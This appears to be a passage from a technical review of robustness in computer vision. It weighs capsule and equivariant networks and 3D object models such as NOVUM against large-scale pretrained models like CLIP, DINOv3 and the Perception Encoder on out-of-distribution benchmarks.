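The original tests seemed to support it. When networks trained on ordinary handwritten digits were tested on digits that had been shifted, rotated, stretched or slanted, a capsule network got 79% right and a convolutional network 66%. But Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, noticed that the convolutional network lacked global average pooling, which most image classifiers use. They repeated the test with a fairer baseline and stopped training each network at about the same accuracy on ordinary digits, so the last column directly compares effective robustness.

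| | Parameters | Ordinary digits | Distorted digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network without pooling | 35.4 million | 99.22% | 66% |
| Capsule network | 13.5 million | 99.23% | 79% |
| Capsule network with shared matrices and no routing | 7.5 million | 99.23% | 93.2% |
| Convolutional network with pooling | 5.3 million | 99.22% | 94.1% |

The simplest and smallest network is the most robust. In a separate ablation, adding dynamic routing to the simplified capsule network lowered accuracy on distorted digits from 93.6% to 90.1%, and using different matrices for different positions lowered it to 80.5%. The two components meant to capture how parts relate to wholes therefore made the network less robust. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), Gu's thesis, also cites work in which every routing method tried did worse than uniform or random routing.

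However, the pooled network did much worse than the capsule network when two digits overlapped, because averaging mixed their features. A convolutional network with large filters and no pooling did best, recognising both digits in 97.1% of the images, compared with 95.2% for the capsule network. These results fit the difficulty that pooled classifiers have with occluded objects, but they also show that a network can preserve information about position without capsules.

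All of this evidence comes from small black-and-white images of digits, where texture and context don't matter. The first published comparison seemed to favour a network with an explicit model of parts, but the networks that did best had no such model. These results are better evidence that weak baselines can mislead than evidence for or against part-based models.

### Building rotation into the network

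An equivariant network has a different kind of built-in geometry. When the image turns, the network's features change in a fixed, known way. In *Benefit of Structured Representations* (November 2026), Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis built a version of ConvNeXt that is equivariant to quarter-turns. Its features come in four groups, one for each orientation, and turning the image by 90° moves each group along by one place:

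[z₀, z₁, z₂, z₃] → [z₁, z₂, z₃, z₀]

The four groups share their filters, so the network has a sixth as many parameters as the standard ConvNeXt. When trained from scratch on nine datasets, it was more accurate than the ConvNeXt on all of them, by 10.3 points on average.

It also did better on three sets of photographs from new sources. The table shows its lead over the standard ConvNeXt, in points.

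| Training images → new images | Lead on familiar images | Lead on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets → Tsinghua Dogs | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| PCam → Camelyon17 (tumour images) | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| SUN397 → Places365 (scenes) | 2.7 | 1.5 |

Hölzl and colleagues present these leads as evidence that the network has learned better representations. That seems right, but the leads on new images are about the same size as the leads on familiar ones. The equivariant network classifies better when training images are few, and there is little sign that it is more robust than expected from its accuracy on familiar images.

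The improvement also doesn't seem to come from coping with rotated images. After a quarter-turn, 69% of the equivariant network's predictions stayed the same, hardly more than the standard network's 66%. Adding rotated images to the standard network's training raised its figure to 90%, but lowered its accuracy on upright images by 7.7 points on average. Datasets in which orientation matters little didn't benefit more. The largest gain, 28 points, was on photographs of aircraft, which are nearly always the same way up.

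Rotating a picture by 90 degrees is a much simpler change than showing the object in a new 3D pose. Rotation rearranges existing pixels, whereas moving the camera above a bus reveals a roof that the first picture didn't show. So the study can't show whether 3D structure helps with unfamiliar viewpoints.

The advantage of built-in geometry shrank as the amount of training data grew. The equivariant network's lead over the standard ConvNeXt fell by 9.7 points for each tenfold increase in training images, and the fitted line reaches zero at about 267,000 images. When both networks trained first on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs and then on the nine datasets, the standard ConvNeXt led by 2.8 points on average. It also led by 4.5 points on ImageNetV2.

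## Large-scale pretraining as the alternative

The largest pretrained models learn from more than a thousand times as many images as ImageNet contains. They have no built-in parts or meshes and use no pose labels. The best of them classify 88% of the photographs in ObjectNet correctly, compared with about a third for a typical ImageNet network. If more training data can produce this accuracy, a 3D model of each class may be unnecessary.

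### Learning from captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of networks. One turns an image into a single vector, and the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. They learn from captioned images on the web:

1. The program takes a large batch of images and captions and computes a vector for each.
2. It measures the cosine similarity between every image and every caption.
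3. A contrastive loss pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the batch.

To classify a photograph, the program needs only the names of the classes. It puts each name into a sentence such as "a photo of a bus" and computes that sentence's vector, t(y). Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, give the probability of class y for an image x as

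P(y | x) = exp(cos(f(x), t(y)) / γ) / Σ exp(cos(f(x), t(y′)) / γ), with the sum over all classes y′

Here f(x) is the image's vector, and γ is a learned number that controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. If γ is 0.01 and the only classes are bus and lorry, similarities of 0.28 to bus and 0.25 to lorry give bus a probability of 0.95. This is zero-shot classification, because the model uses no labelled examples from the benchmark. The model represents a bus by one vector, whereas NOVUM stores about 1,100.

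One vector may be enough because the word "bus" appears in captions for many kinds of image, including photographs, drawings and toy adverts. A background or surface that predicts the word in one kind of image often fails to predict it in another.

The largest CLIP model of 2021 and ResNet-101 were both about 76% accurate on ImageNet. But CLIP scored about 72% on ObjectNet and 60% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, while ResNet-101 scored 33% and 25%. CLIP's accuracy on these datasets was far higher than its ImageNet accuracy would predict, based on the trend that nearly all earlier classifiers had followed. The comparison somewhat overstates CLIP's advantage because, as Shi and colleagues noted, ImageNet matches ResNet-101's training data but not CLIP's.

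The training data seem to matter more than the use of language. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, cite earlier experiments that compared the effects of captions, the loss function and the training images, and found that the images played a key role. They also cite a finding that combining two sources of data gave a model an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone, which is evidence against quantity alone as the explanation.

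### Learning from images alone

DINO, also from 2021, learns without captions or labels. It trains two copies of a network, a student and a teacher:

1. The program cuts several crops from one photograph and alters their colours.
2. The student and the teacher receive different crops. Each outputs probabilities over a long list of categories that have no names or fixed meanings.
3. The student's loss is −Σ P_teacher log P_student, which is lowest when its probabilities match the teacher's.
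4. The teacher's weights follow the student's as a running average, much as NOVUM's stored features follow the features of its training images.

If the teacher is given a whole bus and the student only a door and a wheel, the student is trained to match the teacher's output for the whole bus. This resembles practice at recognising occluded objects. *DINO-QPM* (2026) notes that DINO, unlike contrastive learning, needs no wrong candidates. Without them, the teacher and student could give the same output for every image. To prevent this, the method adjusts the teacher's outputs.

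The latest version, DINOv3, has 7 billion parameters. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), Meta trained it on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, then used it to train a family of smaller networks. Long training degrades the feature map, so DINOv3 adds a loss term that preserves the similarities between patches within an image. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026), which reuses DINOv3's training set, reports that the set also includes ImageNet photographs.

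### Scores on unfamiliar images

Four test sets have become standard for these models. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that researchers chose because ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet got them wrong. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ObjectNet shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places.

*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a CLIP-style model that Meta trained on 5.4 billion captioned images and 22 million captioned videos. The table also includes SigLIP 2, Google's model of the same type. The rows marked "linear" come from *DINOv3* (2025) and use a fixed backbone with a simple classification head trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

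| | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 66.7% | 47.9% | 74.0% | 46.1% | – |
| Perception Encoder, smallest, zero-shot | 78.4% | 62.4% | 88.7% | 66.1% | 71.9% |
| Perception Encoder, largest, zero-shot | 85.4% | 92.6% | 96.5% | 76.5% | 88.2% |
| SigLIP 2, zero-shot | 85.0% | 90.5% | 96.6% | 77.4% | 88.0% |
| Perception Encoder, largest, linear | 89.3% | 89.0% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 80.2% |
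| DINOv2, linear | 87.3% | 81.7% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| DINOv3, linear | 88.4% | 86.9% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 79.0% |

These results are the best argument for scale because one network with a standard architecture handles drawings, odd viewpoints and photographs chosen because earlier models misclassified them. It also covers animals and other classes that no neural object volume can yet represent. The scores date from 2025, so the best current models may score higher.

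Model size helps most on the hardest tests. From the smallest to the largest Perception Encoder, accuracy rises by 7 points on ImageNet, 16 on ObjectNet and 30 on ImageNet-A. Part of this gain comes from resolution, since the largest model receives images with four times as many pixels. The score of 88.2% on ObjectNet covers only the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. With all 313 classes as possible answers, accuracy is 79.0%.

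Training technique contributes too. Bolya and colleagues changed their training recipe one step at a time, with a fixed set of 2.3 billion captioned images and roughly constant computation. Finishing training with larger images added 0.5 points on ImageNet but 1.4 on an average of six tests, most of them OOD. Stronger cropping, colour changes and flips added 2.4 points on ObjectNet, so augmentation helps even when a model is trained on billions of images.

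DINOv3, which was trained without captions, comes within about 2 points of the Perception Encoder on every test when both use a linear head, so captions aren't essential. With a head trained on ImageNet, the largest Perception Encoder gains 4 points on ImageNet but loses between 4 and 8 on each of the other tests. Two teams ran these tests, so differences in their set-ups may explain some of this. A likely reason for the rest is that training on ImageNet's labels favors features that predict the class only in ImageNet's photographs. If so, training a large model further on a small benchmark could make it less robust.

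Robustness to one kind of shift doesn't guarantee robustness to another. Huang and colleagues found that CLIP ViT-B/16, which classifies paintings fairly well, averaged only 25.5% accuracy on the corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C. They tried more than 20 methods that adjust CLIP or its predictions at test time, without labels. The best method for corrupted images raised accuracy to 30.9%, while a different method did best on natural shifts.

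### Has the training set already covered the test?

ImageNet-Sketch is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on photographs, but it may not be for a model trained on much of the web, which includes many drawings. If CLIP has memorised similar images, its high scores are weak evidence of how well it would handle conditions that are new to it.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this with LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of only 0.04%. A CLIP model was also more accurate on sketches that resembled LAION images, classifying 35% correctly when LAION had nothing very similar and up to 69% when it contained a duplicate.

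This correlation might arise because common kinds of sketch are easier to classify, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images from the training set and retrained CLIP. They started with 199 million images after discarding duplicates. Removing the images most similar to the test set lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number at random. Removing the 100 million least similar images, about half the set, did not lower accuracy. For this test, the content of the images therefore mattered more than their number.

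Their main experiment was more precise:

1. For each test sketch, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set and noted its similarity, say 0.6.
2. They deleted every LAION image whose similarity to that sketch was higher than 0.6.
3. They repeated this for all the sketches and trained CLIP on what remained.

By this measure, the sketches were then no more familiar to CLIP than to a network trained on ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy on the corresponding tests fell only slightly and remained high overall. Near copies of the test images therefore can't explain most of CLIP's advantage.

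The rule removes only drawings that are too close to a particular test image, so many remain in the training set, and CLIP could learn from them what drawings are like in general. In 2024, several of the same researchers removed whole styles instead. CLIP models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions, and the researchers concluded that training examples of the same style explain a significant part of CLIP's performance.

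The two experiments are compatible. CLIP can classify a sketch well without a near copy of it in the training data, but it does much better when that data includes other sketches. Web-scale training seems to improve robustness largely by covering more conditions. This is valuable in practice for conditions such as fog and snow, which are common on the web, but it gives less assurance about conditions that are rare there.

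### Distortions that are rare on the web

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built a test from such conditions by applying six artificial distortions, at five strengths each, to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes. Their images are about 70 from LAION on a standard measure of distance between image collections, compared with about 40 for the older ImageNet-C, so the new distortions do seem less familiar. The table shows the accuracy of ViT-H, a large vision transformer with CLIP-style pretraining on about 2 billion images and further training on ImageNet. The last column gives its accuracy after it also trained on the distortions.

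| Distortion | Effect on the image | ViT-H | After training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Alternate squares become lighter or darker | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Glitch | Strips and colours shift sideways | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Overlapping shapes cover the image | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical lines | Bent vertical lines replace the image | 51.2% | 93.6% |
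| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace each tile | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | Patches of other images cover the object | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The last column shows that most of these images still contain enough information to identify the object, but the pretrained network often can't use it until the distortion becomes familiar. Stickers cause the most errors, and they are the distortion most like the pasted cut-outs in occluded PASCAL3D+. Pretraining on billions of images therefore hasn't solved occlusion by misleading objects.

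People also find the images hard. Nineteen volunteers saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose from the 16 classes. For each distortion, Li, Klein and colleagues compared the best volunteer with the best of 58 models. They performed about equally well on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, but the model did far better on the other three distortions, including stickers. In earlier studies of this kind, people had easily outperformed the networks.

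The comparison uses the best model from a larger pool, so it shows what is possible rather than how a typical model performs. The models also made different mistakes from people. On a scale where 0 means only chance overlap and 1 means errors on exactly the same images, agreement ranged from 0 to 0.4. Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that the models use many cues, including background pixels. Using these cues would help on a distorted photograph taken in a normal setting but could hurt when the setting is unusual. All six distortions alter the flat picture, so none tests a new viewpoint.

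Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) built *OODBench* to test vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. It has about 40,000 yes-or-no items on objects from common categories. Each object is either incidental to the scene or has an abnormal form. To find such objects, they ran several CLIP-type models, kept the cases that these models failed to recognise, and had people check them. The 18,000 cases that all the models missed form the hard set, and the 22,000 that only some missed form the simple set.

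*OODBench* tested ten vision-language models, and all of them performed poorly on these items. This is less surprising given that the items were selected for failure, because many such models use a CLIP-type image encoder and probably share CLIP's weaknesses. Recognizing a small object at the edge of a scene is also a different problem from recognizing a bus in fog. The benchmark is good evidence that weaknesses remain, but it can't show how often they matter.

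The strongest systems of late 2026 also lose accuracy on unfamiliar images. In *AdaLoop* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on in-distribution visual puzzles, such as jigsaws and paper folding, and 80.6% on out-of-distribution ones. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 87.6% to 73.0%. The puzzles require reasoning, so naming an object in an unusual photograph may be much easier for these models.

### Objects in unusual poses

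An explicit 3D model should help most when the viewpoint changes. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas et al., 2024) tested people and AI models on images rendered from 3D models of 51 kinds of object, upright and rotated, without a background. They chose between two names for each image, so guessing would score 50%. The five vision networks had all been trained on large collections and then on ImageNet.

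| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Rotation had no effect on people with unlimited time, but it lowered the vision networks' scores by more than 30 points. SWAG, the best of these networks, scored only 70.1% despite having trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. In one example, the networks labelled a stretcher a matchstick, presumably because its legs look like matches, although its overall structure rules out a matchstick.

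The 67.1% figure overstates how often unusual poses cause errors. Ollikka and colleagues chose almost half of the rotated images because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified them, although it fails on only about 14.5% of random poses. On the rotated images that EfficientNet got right, the five networks averaged 80.0% accuracy and people were still nearly perfect. So the selection accounts for only part of the gap between people and networks.

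Gemini's result shows that a model can come close to human accuracy on these images without, as far as is known, using a 3D model of each class. Google has not published enough about Gemini's training to explain why it did so much better than GPT-4o. Gemini was also given the two possible answers before responding, as people were when they had unlimited time. A vision network computes its scores without receiving the two names it must choose between.

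On this task, people did about as well as the vision networks when they had 40 milliseconds to view an image, and reached 88.4% accuracy with 150 milliseconds. The improvement fits the idea that the brain does further processing after a quick first pass, as analysis by synthesis suggests. But Ollikka and colleagues also list simpler explanations, such as gathering more evidence before deciding.

The language models in this study are several generations old, and there seems to be no published test of current ones on the same images. Tests from 2026 instead measure whether models understand how an object or scene has turned. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that nine open models were right 84.2% of the time about whether an object had rotated. They averaged only 37.1% when judging the rotation against a 90° threshold, where guessing gives 33.3% and people score 93.3%.

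Larger models don't reliably do better on such tasks. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), models had to identify a scene after the viewpoint had changed by at least 45°. None of the 14 open models, which ranged from 1 billion to 235 billion parameters, scored above 31%, where guessing would score 25%. As models in one family got larger, their accuracy rose from 30% to 75% from the original viewpoint but fell from 29% to 20% from new viewpoints. GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model, scored between 15% and 75%, depending on the condition.

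The models may still recognise a rotated bus as a bus, because a classifier can assign the same class from every angle without representing the angle. Even NOVUM often predicts the right class but the wrong pose.

### Do pretrained models learn 3D structure unaided?

Researchers often test what a backbone has learned by freezing it and training a linear layer to predict one property from its features. Ma and colleagues did this for pose on ImageNet3D, using backbones of the same size. The table shows how often the predicted pose was within 30° of the true pose.

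| Backbone | What it learned from | Pose within 30° |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Matching crops of 142 million images | 56.3% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden parts of ImageNet images | 46.6% |
| DINO | Matching crops of ImageNet images | 42.0% |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 39.7% |
| DeiT III | Class labels | 36.6% |

Models therefore learn some pose information without pose labels, but how much depends on the training task. Training on class labels or captions produces the least, probably because captions rarely mention which way an object is facing.

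*DINOv3* reports a similar contrast on a harder test, in which features are used to match the same point on an object across views. DINOv3's features correctly matched 64.4% of points, compared with 49.4% for SigLIP 2 and 39.9% for the Perception Encoder. For matching points between different objects of the same class, the scores were 58.7% for DINOv3, 42.6% for SigLIP 2 and 23.1% for the Perception Encoder.

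The Perception Encoder has the best zero-shot score on ObjectNet but the worst scores here for matching parts across views, so robust classification evidently doesn't require an output that can do this matching. Some of the missing information may still exist inside the network. Bolya and colleagues found that its best features for spatial tasks are in intermediate layers and that the final layers don't preserve them.

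*PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) examined 31 pretrained networks without training anything on top of them. If features represent pose, two views of an object should have more similar features the closer their poses are. The paper defines the true similarity of two rotations as 1 − d/π, where d is the angle between them in radians, and tests whether feature similarity ranks 162 rendered views of each object in the same order as true similarity. Most networks' features captured pose to some degree, but larger networks didn't consistently do better. The smallest DINOv3, with 21 million parameters, outperformed the largest DINOv2, with 1.1 billion, on real photographs.

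Yeasmin and colleagues also cite an earlier study by El Banani and colleagues, which found that pretrained models capture depth and surface direction well in a single view but become inconsistent across large changes in viewpoint. NOVUM gets the link between such views from its pose labels.

Training on several views of the same scene can supply this link without a model of any object. The network VGGT is trained to predict the depth of each pixel and the position of each camera from several photographs of a scene. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) compares people and models at picking the odd one out of three images, two of which show the same object from different angles. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0%, people 78.9% and DINOv2 28.5%.

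VGGT starts from DINOv2's features, so the multi-view training probably accounts for most of its improvement over DINOv2. The comparison is slightly uneven because VGGT processes two images together, while Bonnen and colleagues measured only the similarity of DINOv2's separate outputs for each image. VGGT also learned from known depths and camera positions, not just ordinary pictures. Its success supports the idea that 3D information is a useful training signal, as it may be in NOVUM.

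Multi-view models also have weaknesses. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) found that a few sideways photographs in a set made all five models it tested, including VGGT, estimate camera positions less accurately, and that the models' confidence did not reliably indicate these errors.

### Comparing pretrained models with NOVUM

None of these studies compares the two approaches like for like. Jesslen and colleagues tested NOVUM against ordinary-sized networks on PASCAL3D+ and OOD-CV, while the scores for the Perception Encoder and DINOv3 come from ImageNet's variants and ObjectNet. NOVUM's 85% on OOD-CV covers 10 classes and the Perception Encoder's 88% on ObjectNet covers 113, so the similar scores don't show which model is more robust.

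The closest comparison is pose estimation on ImageNet3D. The linear layer on DINOv2 estimated the pose to within 30° on 56.3% of images, and the 3D compositional model that Yuan and colleagues trained on nearly the same classes did so on 57.6%. A general-purpose backbone with a very simple head therefore almost matches a specialised 3D model at a task it was built for. But the images are ordinary photographs, so the comparison doesn't test which model copes better with occlusion or bad weather.

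The rules on training data also differ. The OOD-CV Challenge barred outside data except for ImageNet pretraining, so a model trained on billions of web images would break its rules. Such a model may also have trained on some of OOD-CV's test photographs, which come from web searches. PASCAL3D+ takes many of its photographs from ImageNet, which is part of DINOv3's training data. NOVUM has a different advantage because it trains with pose labels.

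Large-scale pretraining can be combined with 3D object representations, as in *DINeMo*, which uses DINOv2's features to match photographs to a mesh. A fair test would put a NOVUM-style head and an ordinary head on the same pretrained backbone, train both on the same photographs, and test them on pictures taken after the backbone's training data were collected. If the 3D head did better on occluded objects and unfamiliar poses, explicit 3D structure would be improving robustness beyond what large-scale pretraining had achieved.
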